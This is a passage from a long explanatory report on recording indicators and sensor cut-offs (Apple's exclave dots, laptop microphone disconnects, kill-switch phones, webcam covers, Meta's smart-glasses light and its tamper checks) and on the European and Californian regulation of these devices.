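| What the attacker controls | Original iOS 14 dot | Exclave dot | Lamp on the sensor's power supply |
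|---|---|---|---|
| The kernel | Can hide it | Can't hide it, if Apple's claim is right | Can't hide it |
| The exclaves as well | Can hide it | Can probably hide it | Can't hide it |
| Apple's own updates | Can hide it | Can probably hide it | Can't hide it |

Readers of Schneier's post suggested that Apple itself might be the attacker. One suspected that Apple preferred software so that it could comply if a government ordered it to disable the indicator. He offered no evidence for this, but he was right that a software update can't change a circuit board's wiring.

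Other readers doubted that drawing the dot was enough. One asked what would stop malicious software from painting over it a moment later. Another suggested that a full-screen game could turn the area around the dot green whenever it used the camera, so that even a correctly drawn dot would blend in. He argued that the underlying problem was showing the warning on the same display that the suspect program uses. On-screen signs that an AI agent is controlling a computer have the same problem.

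The checks that Apple described in November address part of this problem. The display exclave checks that nearby pixels don't obscure the dot, and the Exclave Indicator Controller withholds the full recording until it has confirmed that the indicator is visible. These checks should at least make it harder to paint over the dot or surround it with green. But Apple described them for the iPhone, and it is less clear that the MacBook Neo has them. One commenter, Rick Auricchio, wrote that his son had worked on the system at Apple from 2021 to 2024 and that it also verifies that a physical screen is connected. If this second-hand account is correct, that check would prevent one simple way of hiding the dot.

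The strongest point in the design's favour is that an exclave could protect the orange microphone dot as well as the green camera dot. A laptop normally has no lamp for its microphone, and Apple's microphone cut-off works only when the lid is closed. Rambo called the microphone protection a bonus over the camera-only lamp. Another of Schneier's readers, Vesselin Bontchev, gave the same reason for preferring Apple's approach to a light on the camera's power supply.

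Apple has confirmed this benefit for the newest iPhones. For the MacBook Neo, the only source is Rambo, because Apple's March statement is about the camera feed and the November list includes only the laptop's camera indicator. A maker could also combine a wired lamp for the camera with an exclave dot for the microphone.

### Inside the exclaves

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a working bypass of the isolated indicator. Predator's technique, as Avraham and Ke describe it, intercepts messages inside SpringBoard, which the newer design no longer relies on to protect the dot. The flaw Tsytsarkin described was in the main operating system's audio service and did not involve breaking into an exclave.

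*Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator Lights* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a forthcoming Black Hat talk by the security researcher Stefan Esser. Esser writes that his team began with one bug in an exclave service, which gave them a foothold on older devices. They then ran an AI agent in a research environment they had built, and it kept finding bugs until the team could run their own code inside exclaves on the newest devices too. The talk will show how they combined these bugs to move from one exclave to the next.

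Esser describes the indicator light as the team's eventual "goal" and promises to discuss what it takes to "tinker with" it. He does not say that they turned on a camera or microphone while keeping the indicator off. Running code in one exclave doesn't automatically give control of the indicator, because Apple also separates the exclaves from one another, and the controller still has to release the recording.

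Even so, the abstract is the best public evidence for Jha's side of the dispute. It describes attackers getting past the kernel on the kind of system that Gruber and Rambo were defending. Rambo's narrower claim, that control of the kernel isn't enough, could still be true, since the team needed several more bugs. But the AI agent found many of those bugs, so the extra work may deter attackers less than it would have when Apple designed the system.

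Apple can correct bugs in an exclave with a software update, whereas Brocker and Checkoway found no firmware fix that could secure the older iSight cameras.

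## Switches and shutters that cut a sensor off

Lamps and on-screen dots show that a sensor is running. A cut-off switch or shutter is meant to stop the sensor from picking anything up, so it can protect people even when nobody is looking at the device. That would have helped the Hacker News commenter who worried most about pictures taken while he was away from the screen.

A switch also fails differently from a light. The owner has to set it beforehand and can forget. Even when set, it may disconnect one sensor but leave on another that picks up similar information. People also take the switch's position as a sign that the sensor is off, but the sensor can stay on if the switch only signals software to stop it and the software doesn't.

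### Apple's microphone disconnect

Apple's microphone cut-off activates when people close the laptop, which they do anyway, so they don't have to remember a separate step. One or more sensors detect the closed lid, for instance from a magnetic field or the hinge angle, and send a signal through simple circuitry that can't be reprogrammed. This circuitry ignores brief flickers in the signal and can wait up to half a second before disabling the microphone. Depending on the model, it either blocks the wires that carry sound data to the main chip or withholds a signal that the microphone needs to run.

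Apple calibrates the lid sensors that need it during production, then permanently locks the sensitive settings so software can't later change what counts as a closed lid. On the first iSight, any program could change a sensor setting, which was one of two weaknesses that made it possible to record with the light off.

Every Mac laptop with Apple's own processors has the disconnect, and so does every Intel model with the T2 chip. Hardware alone does the work on these models:

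- all laptops with Apple's own processors
- all T2 laptops from 2019 or later
- all 13-inch MacBook Pros and all MacBook Airs with the T2 chip

Apple laptops with a T2 chip or Apple silicon disconnect the microphone when the lid is closed. The disconnect is designed to stop any software, including firmware, from turning the microphone on. Apple says most of these models do this in hardware alone, but it leaves the larger 2018 MacBook Pros off that list and doesn't explain what else is involved on them.

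Closing the lid of an Apple laptop disconnects the microphone and covers the camera, which stays connected. iPads released since 2020 also disconnect the microphone, but only when the owner closes a case that meets Apple's specifications. Unlike a laptop, an iPad has a second camera on its back, which most cases leave uncovered.

While the laptop is open, its owner has only the on-screen dot to show that the microphone is running.

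### The mute button on an Echo Flex

Smart speakers have a mute button, usually with a red light that turns on when the microphone is off. An owner can't tell by looking whether that light is wired to the microphone's power or controlled by software.

Hackaday, an electronics website, describes how an investigator known as Electronupdate set out to answer this for the Echo Flex, a small Amazon speaker. Inside the case, the markings on the tiny components were confusing, and a suspicious owner would have no reason to believe them anyway. So Electronupdate opened the components too and identified them from the circuits on the silicon inside.

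The mute button's circuit includes a Schmitt trigger, a flip-flop and a NAND gate. A Schmitt trigger cleans up an unsteady electrical signal, such as one from a button. A flip-flop stays in one of two states until something changes it, and a NAND gate combines two signals into one. All three are simple fixed circuits that don't run programs. Electronupdate's analysis indicated that the red light comes on when the microphone has no power, so the button appears to actually cut the microphone off.

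This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most indicators. Someone with no stake in the product traced the circuit down to the silicon, which nobody has publicly done for Apple's newer camera lights. But the result covers only one unit of one speaker model, and few owners could repeat the work.

### Detecting a microphone from outside

In *TickTock*, Ramesh, Hadi and colleagues (2022) tried to detect whether a microphone was on without opening the device or trusting its software. Most laptops have digital microphones, which convert sound into data themselves. To do this, the microphone needs a clock signal, a steady electrical pulse that repeats more than a million times a second, and laptops normally supply it only during recording.

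Connectors and bends in the cables leak a little of the signal as electromagnetic waves, which a probe held against the casing can pick up. The frequency and the best place for the probe differ between laptop models, so somebody has to find them once for each model by comparing readings with the microphone on and off. After that, the detector can act as a microphone light that malware on the laptop can't switch off.

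Ramesh and colleagues tested 30 laptops and found the clock signal on 27 of them. On those 27, the detector correctly reported a recording in 99.6 percent of readings and gave no false alarms while the laptops were idle. When running live, it needed about half a second to reach that accuracy.

The three failures were all MacBooks. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that the aluminium case and short cables contained the signal. They tried ten more MacBook models with better equipment and found a distinctive signal on four, but at odd frequencies that they couldn't confidently link to the microphone. So their method would be hard to use to check Apple's claim about the lid.

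Playing sound was a bigger problem. On 20 of the 27 laptops, the speakers used the same clock as the microphone, so playing a video could set off the detector. While sound was playing, the detector correctly reported the microphone as off in only 26.2 percent of readings on average. The figure was 83.4 percent for laptops released in 2019 or later, but only six were that new. On two laptops, an older version of Linux kept the clock running all the time, so the detector almost always reported a recording. Owners who got a warning whenever they played music would soon ignore the warnings.

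The prototype was also a stack of laboratory equipment beside the laptop, which Ramesh and colleagues hoped to shrink to the size of a USB stick. The prototype worked less well on other kinds of device, finding the clock on 21 of 40 phones, tablets, plug-in webcams and smart speakers. Many of the devices on which it failed had analogue microphones, which don't need a clock.

Two of the eight smart speakers in that group, Facebook's Portal Mini and the second-generation Google Nest Hub, stopped the clock when muted. Four others, including the Google Home Mini, kept a similar signal running whether they were muted or not, so Ramesh and colleagues concluded that software probably did the muting. They found no usable signal on the remaining two.

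Their conclusion about the four is plausible but not certain, because hardware can silence a microphone without stopping its clock, as Apple does on some models by blocking the data wires. If software does control the muting, an intruder who takes over that software could turn the microphone back on. If the same software also controls the red light, the speaker could still look muted.

Emissions other than clock signals also reveal what a machine is doing, and overseers could in principle measure the emissions of AI chips in a similar way.

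### Phones and laptops with kill switches

A few companies sell phones and laptops with external cut-off switches, which they usually call kill switches. Purism, which makes privacy-focused computers, is the best known. Its laptops have one switch for the camera and microphone and another for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. According to Purism's *Kill Switches*, its Librem 5 phone has these two and a third that cuts power to the cellular modem, which connects the phone to the mobile network.

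The third switch, which cuts power to the modem, affected the design of the whole phone. Many phones combine the modem and main processor in a single chip, so a switch can't cut power to one without the other. Purism put the modem on a separate card, which the owner can also remove.

The Librem 5 also has motion sensors, a light sensor, a proximity sensor and a satellite positioning receiver, each of which can reveal information about the user. Researchers have worked out what people were typing from a phone's small movements, and have used a phone's light sensor to map the arrangement of a home. A switch for every sensor would have taken up too much space and made the phone more complicated to use, so Purism cuts power to these sensors only when all three of the phone's switches are off, which it calls Lockdown Mode.

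Somebody who wants to navigate with stored maps and no network connection has to leave at least one switch on, because the positioning receiver otherwise has no power. Purism suggests turning on the camera and microphone switch and then disabling both devices in software, but the owner would then have to trust software again to keep the microphone off. The alternative is to remove the modem card and leave its switch on.

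Madaidan's Insecurities, a website critical of Linux phones, dismisses kill switches as "marketing frills". It argues that the microphone switch is useless because motion sensors can pick up sound, and that turning those off as well requires turning off the network, which leaves little of the phone usable. Motion sensors do offer another way to eavesdrop, but they pick up sound much less well than a microphone, so the switch still greatly limits what an eavesdropper can hear.

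The developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, also object to the Librem 5's switches. In January 2026 they wrote that the switches "aren't correctly implemented" and that they didn't want badly made features that "mislead people". They did not explain what was wrong with the switches, but they may have had the motion sensors in mind. They plan what they call a proper sensor switch for a future generation of phones, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

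Other phones divide up the switches differently. The FLX1s, a Linux phone covered in It's FOSS's *This $550 Linux Phone Has Kill Switches That Protect Your Privacy*, has separate switches for the microphone, the cameras and the cellular connection, so an owner can make a phone call with the cameras off. On the Librem 5, turning off the cameras also turns off the microphone. *Modular phone promises total privacy at the flick of a switch* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes the Brax Wink, then an upcoming product, as having a physical switch that disables its network connection, microphones, camera and sensors.

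Buyers could easily misunderstand the HIROH phone's two privacy controls. Murena, which supplies the phone's software, states in *Meet your everyday privacy HIROH* that the first physically disconnects the cameras and microphone. Ubergizmo (2026) correctly explained that those sensors stay inaccessible even if malware compromises the operating system. The second control turns off cellular, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and NFC, and Murena calls it a "software-based toggle". However, Hipolito (2025), in *HIROH unveils privacy smartphone with dual kill switches, USD $999*, reported both as hardware switches. An owner who believed that report would expect the second control to keep working even if malware had taken over the phone.

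| Device | What hardware switches cut | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Purism's laptops | Camera and microphone; Wi-Fi and Bluetooth | Camera and microphone share a switch |
| Librem 5 | Cameras and microphone; Wi-Fi and Bluetooth; cellular modem | Other sensors lose power only when all three switches are off |
| FLX1s | Microphone; cameras; cellular connection | No separate switch for Wi-Fi |
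| HIROH | Cameras and microphone | The connectivity control is software |
| Brax Wink | Network, microphones, camera and sensors | Not yet on sale in October 2026 |

Android phones without any of these switches have a software equivalent called Sensors Off. As InternetUA's *Прихована функція Android дає змогу миттєво вимкнути всі датчики смартфона* (2026) explains, apps can still request sensor data when it is on, but Android stops giving them real data. It covers the camera, microphone, and motion, light and proximity sensors, so it blocks an ordinary spying app from more sensors than HIROH's hardware switch does. It does not protect against an intruder who controls Android itself, because the sensors still have power and their data still passes through Android.

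Even a real switch can be hard to read. Purism's documentation includes a glossary because people disagree about whether a kill switch that is "on" means the sensor is on or off. Purism uses "on" to mean that the sensor has power, and the switch is up in that position. A visitor who sees a Purism phone on a table is unlikely to know this.

### Why people trust a shutter

People rarely have this trouble with a piece of tape. Do and colleagues attribute this to a physical intuition that humans evolved over millions of years. Everyone understands that an opaque object blocks a camera and can see that it is in place, whereas a mute button's mechanism is hidden inside the case.

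They propose three principles for designing controls that people will trust:

1. The user changes the sensor's state with a physical action whose effect is obvious, such as covering a lens.
2. The user can see what state the sensor is in, and a physical link guarantees that what they see is true.
3. The sensor turns off by itself when the user has finished, and turns on only when the user deliberately does something.

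Tape meets the first two principles but not the third, because the user has to remember to apply it. *Smart Webcam Cover*, by Do, Park and colleagues, reports a survey of 200 people in the United States who covered their webcams. Of these, 61.5 percent could recall a specific, recent occasion when they had forgotten to cover the camera and would have wanted it covered. The survey asked about a single occasion because people are bad at estimating how often they forget, so the figure doesn't show how much of the time their cameras were exposed.

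Some of the 15 people interviewed afterwards were frightened or embarrassed to find the camera uncovered, even if they had been doing nothing private. Others were not bothered. One reasoned that covering the camera "eight out of ten times" was still better than never covering it. Another noticed the open cover from across the room after a shower and dressed elsewhere because walking over to the laptop was too much trouble.

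Do, Park and colleagues built a laptop camera cover that closes automatically. It is a film fixed over the lens that is opaque unless an electric current makes it clear, so the camera stays covered if the battery runs out. A small light sensor detects when the laptop's camera light goes out, and the film then turns opaque. The cover has no electrical connection to the laptop, so malware can't send it commands.

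In the first version, the film also turned clear automatically when the camera light came on, so an attacker who could operate the light could have uncovered the camera remotely. In the final version, the user has to press a button to clear the film, and only the closing is automatic.

The cover's film blurs the camera's view whenever the indicator light is off, so Brocker and Checkoway's program, which recorded through the iSight with the light off, would have captured only a blur. The cover gives less protection during a video call, when the light is on and the film is clear. Do, Park and colleagues excluded that case from their design.

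Twenty people who used webcam covers trusted the final version more than a manual cover to be closed when they wanted it closed. They saw both only on video, so the study doesn't show whether they would tolerate the device on their own laptops. The prototype needed charging about once a day. One component was too tall for the 1.5 millimetres of safe clearance between a MacBook's screen and keyboard, though the team thought they could move it.

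A cover can't cut off a microphone as it can a camera, because sound passes through and around most barriers. Candid Mic, a small wireless microphone by Do and colleagues, therefore makes its power connection visible. It is powered by light and sits in a hinged case. Opening the case joins the exposed wires at the hinge, and closing it pulls them apart, so the user can see that the microphone has no power. A patch on the case also changes from magenta to green when it receives power.

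Sixteen people who worried about smart speakers recording them trusted this microphone more than an ordinary speaker with a mute button. The studies were small, included only people who were already concerned, and measured trust, which can be misplaced. Do and colleagues acknowledge this and warn of "privacy theater", in which a maker adds a reassuring physical gesture that does little or nothing. For instance, a hidden store of charge could keep a microphone like theirs running after the user closes the case. A visible gap in a wire is convincing, but somebody still has to check that the microphone has no other source of power.

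### The wake word

Voice assistants are the hardest case for a cut-off switch. A smart speaker has to detect its wake word, such as "Alexa", before it can respond, so its microphone must be on whenever the owner might want to use it. A switch can therefore protect people only when they are willing to do without the assistant.

The rest of the time, they depend on software to ignore everything except the wake word. Do and colleagues note that this software is unreliable, and a speaker may mishear ordinary conversation as the wake word and start recording it.

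An outside detector couldn't show what the software did with the sound from a microphone. Ramesh and colleagues counted a microphone as recording whenever it turned sound into data, even if the software then threw the data away. Some microphones have a low-power mode with a slower clock, suited to waiting for a wake word. A detector might be able to recognise that mode, but that wouldn't show whether the software kept the sound.

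Cutting the network instead of the microphone doesn't solve the problem either. Purism points out that software can log a phone's location while it is offline and send the log later, and it can do the same with sound. Many assistants also can't answer without a connection.

Candid Mic avoids the conflict by replacing the wake word with a case that the user opens to speak and closes afterwards. This works for someone sitting beside it, but not for someone across the kitchen with wet hands, and a wake word is useful mainly because it is hands-free. The case also doesn't close by itself, so people could forget to close it, just as they forget to close their webcam covers.

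Apple's HomeView display keeps its microphone on in ambient mode, and isolated software is supposed to discard the audio. This keeps the assistant useful, but people in the room have to trust Apple's software, which they wouldn't have to do if a switch physically disconnected the microphone.

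## Recording lights when the device's owner wants them dark

The recording light on a pair of smart glasses protects bystanders from the wearer, whereas camera lights on laptops and phones mostly protect the user from other people, such as a criminal who has broken into the device's software. The light on the glasses sits on the front of the frame, where the wearer can't see it. A wearer who wants to film in secret has the strongest reason to disable the light and, as the owner, can work on the glasses at home for as long as it takes.

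Wiring the light to the sensor's power supply is the safest arrangement for a laptop, but it does little to stop an owner who wants to record secretly, because they can cover or break the light while the camera keeps running. To protect bystanders, camera glasses also need tamper detection with automatic shutdown, which means they check that the light is working and visible and turn off the camera if it isn't. An owner who breaks the light should then be left with glasses that can't record.

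Meta has tried this on more devices than anyone else. Sales of its glasses passed 7 million pairs in 2025, according to *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026).

### How Meta's safeguards developed

The first of these glasses went on sale in 2021, when the company was still called Facebook. Regulators had doubts about the light from the start. All Global News' *Facebook Smart Glasses Privacy Concerns* reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked Facebook to show that the light effectively alerted bystanders to recording. Italy's regulator had already raised similar concerns.

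According to Meta's (2026) answers to common questions, a white light on the front of the current glasses blinks briefly for a photo and continuously during a video. It has no off switch. The wearer also hears a shutter sound, but Meta considers it impractical to make that sound loud enough for people at a distance. Meta also points out that phones and action cameras have no such light. That is a fair point, but a person filming with a phone usually has to hold it up and aim it, which signals to others that they may be recording.

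Since the second generation, Meta's glasses have checked whether the recording light is covered. If they detect something blocking it, the camera stays off until the light is clear.

In 2025, 404 Media, a technology news site, reported on a hobbyist who charged a small fee to disable the light permanently. The glasses still worked and looked new, so nobody facing the wearer could tell that the light had been disabled. The check for a covered light did not prevent this because, according to PPC Land, a news site about digital marketing, it dealt only with simple obstruction, such as tape or a finger, and not with a light that somebody had altered or destroyed.

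Meta responded on July 7, 2026 with an update that disables the camera if the glasses detect that someone has physically tampered with the light or destroyed it. 9to5Google describes the update as mandatory. Meta said that no other kind of camera had such a safeguard.

Seven weeks later, Meta had to issue another fix. Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026) explains that the glasses had checked the light only when a recording began, so the camera kept recording if the light was covered afterwards. On August 27, Meta vice president Alex Himel announced that the camera would now stop if someone covered the light during a recording.

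*Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording* (Kuo, 2026) describes the working light as having changed from a precondition, which the software tests once, to an invariant, which has to stay true throughout the recording. Testing only once saved power, which matters because glasses have very small batteries. But it relied on a light that worked at the start continuing to work, even though the wearer might have good reason to interfere with it. An independent test confirmed in September that the fix works, according to TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit*.

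| Stage | What the glasses check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | Nothing that Meta has described | Any covered or broken light |
| Second generation | Whether something covers the light when recording starts | A destroyed light; a light covered later |
| July 2026 update | Also whether the light has suffered damage | A light covered after recording starts |
| August 2026 update | Whether something covers the light during the recording as well | Whatever happens between one check and the next |

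The last gap may be very small, but Kuo notes that Meta has not published the time between checks, which determines how much a wearer could still film before the camera cuts out. Meta also has not said how the glasses detect a blocked or broken light, or whether the August fix works the same way on all the models that received the July update.

### A device that checks itself in its owner's hands

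Each of Meta's fixes dealt with a weakness that people were already exploiting. That is normal in security, but the glasses are in a worse position than most products because the adversary owns them and has physical access to every part of the check: the part that measures whether the light is shining, the part that interprets the measurement, and the part that stops the camera.

Kuo points out that any device's check on itself works only until somebody is prepared to alter the device. Kuo also states that the checks run on the same chip as the camera, which is probably an inference, since Meta has not disclosed the method. The argument doesn't depend on this, because the owner would also have physical control of a separate chip in the same frame.

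The owner can also work unobserved, and a failed attempt ruins at most one pair of glasses. One skilled person can do the work for many customers who lack the skills, as 404 Media found. Meta's improvements therefore have to defeat the most skilled person who offers the service, rather than the average wearer.

Meta's main advantage is that it can update glasses it has already sold, and it changed their behaviour this way twice in one summer. But an update can only make better use of the parts already in the frame. Kuo concludes that the lasting remedy is new hardware.

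A stricter check also inconveniences honest wearers. Hair, a hat or dirt might block the light for a moment, and the light can wear out. Owners will complain if the glasses shut down the camera every time, but tolerating short or partial obstructions leaves some room for people who want to hide the light.

Himel argues that "only a tiny minority" try to get around the protections and that the effort they put in shows the measures are working. Meta has not published how many attempts it has detected, so outsiders can't check the first claim. Even if only one buyer in a thousand disabled the light, that would be about 7,000 pairs from the 2025 sales alone. Kuo disputes the second claim, citing an Engadget report from August that a cheap accessory could defeat the light without the glasses detecting it.

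Even so, the checks probably deter most people who are merely tempted to film secretly. Instead of just covering the light with a scrap of tape, a wearer has to plan ahead, and perhaps pay somebody and risk ruining the glasses. That won't stop a determined stalker. Engineers who design tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips face an owner with the same advantages and far more money, but inspectors can visit a data centre to look for tampering, which nobody does with a stranger's glasses.

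### Observing without recording

Meta promises that the light blinks when the glasses capture a photo or video "for your gallery", meaning one that the wearer can keep and share. Himel used the same phrase in August. The promise doesn't cover an AI assistant using the camera without saving anything to the gallery.

Hamburg's data protection authority examined how the light behaves when the wearer talks to Meta AI, the built-in assistant, about their surroundings. PPC Land reports that the light stays off on the second-generation glasses and glows dimly on the first generation. The first-generation light also flashes brightly for about a second when the wearer takes a photo.

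The assistant presumably needs at least one picture to answer a question about what is in front of the wearer. If so, the camera on the newer glasses can run while the light is dark, so the light can't simply share the sensor's power supply. Meta decides which uses of the camera turn the light on. The tamper checks make sure that the light works when Meta's design calls for it, but they don't affect how often the design does so.

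The first generation's light made a rudimentary distinction, glowing dimly when the assistant was using the camera and brightly when the wearer was saving a picture. Few bystanders could have known what the difference meant. The newer glasses dropped the distinction, but their light switches between fully off and bright during a video, and the Hamburg investigators thought this contrast made recording somewhat easier to notice.

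In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta was testing prototype glasses with a feature called "super sensing" (summarised in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*). The glasses would record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds, so that the wearer could later ask the AI about what they had seen or heard. Meta would not store the raw footage and sound, and the wearer would have no access to them.

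Accounts of the plan for the light differ slightly. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that executives have discussed leaving it off while these features are in use and that the plans could change. 9to5Google quotes the Financial Times as saying executives are "currently planning" to leave it off. Meta declined to comment on internal prototypes. A spokesperson pointed instead to the company's Aria research glasses, which she said help people "without capturing photos and videos the way traditional cameras work".

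Meta has a reasonable case for treating this differently from filming. Bystanders would learn very little from a light that blinks all day, and it would drain the battery. If the glasses do discard the pictures, the wearer can't post them online. Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from the German digital industry association, argues more generally that sensing is not automatically recording, and that the rules should distinguish capturing data from processing and storing it.

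Discarding the sound protects people from some uses of it, such as publication, but leaves the wearer with a searchable memory of other people's conversations. The wearer could still ask the glasses what a colleague said over lunch, which may be most of what the colleague would object to about a recording. A light that means "saving to the gallery" would correctly stay dark throughout.

Apple has taken a similar approach to sound on its watches. It says the Audio Intelligence features on its newest models process sound in an exclave and never create a recording, so neither the owner nor Apple can play it back. This is a stronger technical protection than a promise not to store footage, because the main operating system can't reach the sound. However, the watch does produce a brief summary, and owners can save snippets of text. People near the watch are still in much the same position as the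 colleague at lunch, because a summary can reveal what they said even without a recording.

Nobody has yet shown a good way to signal continuous observation by AI. A maker could restore something like the dim glow, with one state for observing and another for saving, but bystanders would have to learn what each state means. The maker could also turn on the light whenever the AI keeps anything derived from other people, such as a summary or a transcript, which is closer to what bystanders want to know. However, no physical trace distinguishes keeping a summary from discarding it, so the light would depend entirely on the maker's software and definition of keeping something.

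The remaining option is to leave the camera out. The smart glasses maker Even Realities does this, and Kuo reports that the company is now worth a billion dollars. Bystanders who can tell its glasses from Meta's have no recording light to interpret.

### Apple's chime

Apple has no smart glasses on the market, but a patent application published on August 13, 2026 sets out a different kind of indicator for small devices. Kuo (2026), in *Apple's Smart Glasses Recording Patent Puts a Microphone in Charge*, quotes and analyses the application, number 2026/0236218, titled *Secure Audio Indicators For Electronic Devices*. It works roughly like this:

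1. A microphone or camera starts capturing.
2. A dedicated secure audio processor generates a sound, so that ordinary app code has no part in it.
3. The device's speaker plays the sound.
4. A secure microphone picks it up and passes it to a secure input processor along what the application calls a "direct (e.g., untamperable) path".
5. That processor verifies "that the audio indicator was output as intended".

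The device therefore checks for the sound of its own warning. This applies the idea behind Meta's check on its light to sound, and moves the check into isolated hardware, much as Apple moved the iPhone's indicator dots into exclaves.

Apple says a compact device may have no room for a light, or nowhere to put one that its user can see. Kuo infers from this that the chime is mainly for the wearer, who can't see the light on the front of the frame. A wearer who presses the shutter hardly needs a chime, and Meta's glasses already play a sound that the wearer can hear. The chime would be more useful when an app or an intruder starts the camera without the wearer's knowledge. The application also mentions alerting "others around the device", so Apple has left open the possibility of warning bystanders.

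Every safeguard that Kuo describes in the application protects against software, such as an app that suppresses the sound or a compromised program that fakes it. Kuo thinks the design would be worth "roughly nothing" against tape over the speaker. That may be too harsh, because a microphone that checks for the chime might also detect that it was muffled, though this would depend on details of a device that nobody has built yet. Eleven days later, writing about Meta's update, Kuo credited Apple with a design that does not depend on the wearer's good faith. The first assessment fits the application better, because isolating the speaker from the operating system doesn't stop the person holding the device from covering it.

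Another Apple application addresses a problem closer to Meta's. According to Telangana Today, *External Recording Indicators* describes a light that emits an encrypted pattern. If the system doesn't detect the pattern, it disables recording. Apple also suggests placing the lights around the camera's lens, where they would be difficult to cover. This placement is attractive because an object that hides the lights will probably get into the picture too, so the protection doesn't depend only on the device detecting that they are covered.

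Apple applies for patents on many things it never makes, so neither document is evidence that it will sell glasses with a camera. Kuo cites a report that Apple had not yet decided whether to include a camera.

### European regulators and the faint light

In Germany, the recording light may determine whether Meta can sell its glasses. German law bans placing on the market any device that looks like an everyday object and is intended to film or listen to people unnoticed. Notebookcheck reports that the penalty is a fine or up to two years in prison, plus confiscation of the profits. The obvious defence for camera glasses is that the light prevents people from being filmed unnoticed, so the strength of that defence depends on how reliably the light does this.

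German authorities disagree about whether the recording light on smart glasses is good enough. Nicolaus (2026), in *Debatte um Smart Glasses*, reports that the Federal Network Agency sees no grounds for a ban at present, because people can recognise a recording from the light. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, told the broadcaster ARD that in his office's tests the light was too faint to see reliably in normal daylight, and he said an outright ban could be possible, according to UC Today's *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe*.

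In August 2026, HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who face online abuse, filed a criminal complaint with the cybercrime unit of the Frankfurt prosecutor's office. HateAid argued that people can hardly tell the second-generation glasses from the ordinary Ray-Bans they copy. It wants sales to stop, and it wants tamper-proof indicators that bystanders notice.

Fuchs's office published its full findings on September 10. Reuter (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*, reports that an interdisciplinary team had taken apart a first-generation pair. According to the findings, the light is only partly perceptible and using the glasses is lawful only in exceptional cases. The investigators found the light on both generations essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. Meta, on its privacy page, calls it "a light you can't miss" and says it tested the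 light for visibility during the day. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, warns in *Smart glasses* that such lights can be difficult to see in some lighting and from some angles. Researchers have separately studied how often bystanders notice the light and understand it.

According to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026), the Hamburg authority reasons that the glasses give people too little notice for the wearer to obtain their informed consent. Under EU data protection law, wearers therefore generally may not record anyone outside their close family and friends, and Meta will usually have no legal basis for training its AI on the recordings. This applies even when the light works as designed and the wearer has not tampered with it, so a wearer could break the law because Meta chose a light that is too faint.

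That would put most of the burden on people who bought the glasses in good faith. In August, *EU privacy regulators eye common approach to risks of AI-enabled smart glasses* (Brandstätter and Howse, 2026) reported that regulators across the EU were preparing a joint statement on transparency, consent and safeguards for the people recorded. The European Data Protection Board, in which these regulators cooperate, published it on October 13. According to Dr. Datenschutz's *EDSA-Stellungnahme*, makers of the glasses and providers of the AI can now also be responsible under data protection law. This possible liability gives makers more reason to fit a brighter light.

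### California's SB 1130

California came close to passing a law specifically about recording lights. State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced SB 1130, the Wearable Device Privacy Protection Act, on February 17, 2026. According to a press release from her office, the bill was aimed at people who record without consent or disable the light, and at companies that make or sell products for disabling it.

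The bill contained two bans on sales, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. One covered any wearable recording device without a light, sound or other indicator prominent enough that "a reasonable person in the vicinity" would know it was recording. The other covered technology designed or marketed to disable such an indicator, or that would mainly be used to do so.

The bill's final version would have required indicators from 2028. It would also have made it a misdemeanour to record people without explicit consent in a place of business where they reasonably expect privacy. For this offence, or for disabling an indicator, a court could have imposed a fine of up to $1,500, a year in county jail, or both. Companies that knowingly sold devices in breach of the rules would have faced civil penalties of up to $2,500. The bill made exceptions for some assistive technology used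 by disabled people.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2026, as LAist's *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses* (2026) reported on October 1. Newsom agreed that reports of invasive uses "demand a legislative response". According to Sataua, he objected that the bill could cover smartwatches and other common devices and that it duplicated existing privacy law. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, had also argued that existing law was enough.

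The objection has some force because California already makes it a crime to record people secretly where they reasonably expect privacy. It is weaker on indicators, since a ban on secret recording doesn't require makers to fit a visible light or stop anyone from selling a service that removes one. Newsom's worry about smartwatches is more substantial, because a watch has little space for a light that a whole room can see. A narrower bill could have covered only devices with cameras. Reyes's office did not tell Sataua whether she would try again, and as of early December 2026 the bill is not law.

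It is uncertain whether SB 1130 would have applied to super sensing, largely because glasses that discard their raw footage may not count as "recording". Louisiana's new law addresses part of this problem more directly by requiring wearers of smart glasses to tell people in a direct conversation when they are recording or transcribing, with some exceptions. The law covers transcription even if no audio is kept, but it doesn't require wearers to notify people nearby who aren't in the conversation. In October, a Pennsylvania House committee advanced a bill that would require visible indicators and forbid devices from using biometric data to identify bystanders.

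### What the law can reach

In addition to its updates, Meta has terms of service that forbid wearers to tamper with the glasses or obscure any feature that signals recording. It removes advertisements for services that disable the light, may ban the accounts behind them, and says it takes legal action against sellers on its own platforms and elsewhere. It has not said how many cases it has brought or how they ended. Kuo observes that a market for these services exists despite the terms, and takes this as a sign that such a clause has little effect.

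The clause against wearers is hard to enforce. A victim filmed secretly with the light disabled has no sign of the recording, so they can't report it. The offence is usually discovered only if the footage surfaces. A year in jail is a serious penalty, but it won't deter many people who expect never to be caught.

Sellers are much easier to find, because they have to advertise to get customers. They are also few compared with the wearers they supply, so stopping one may keep many altered pairs out of use. Meta's legal action and a ban like California's would probably do the most good against sellers. Tamper detection and the law also reinforce each other, because better detection means more wearers need help from specialists, who risk prosecution.

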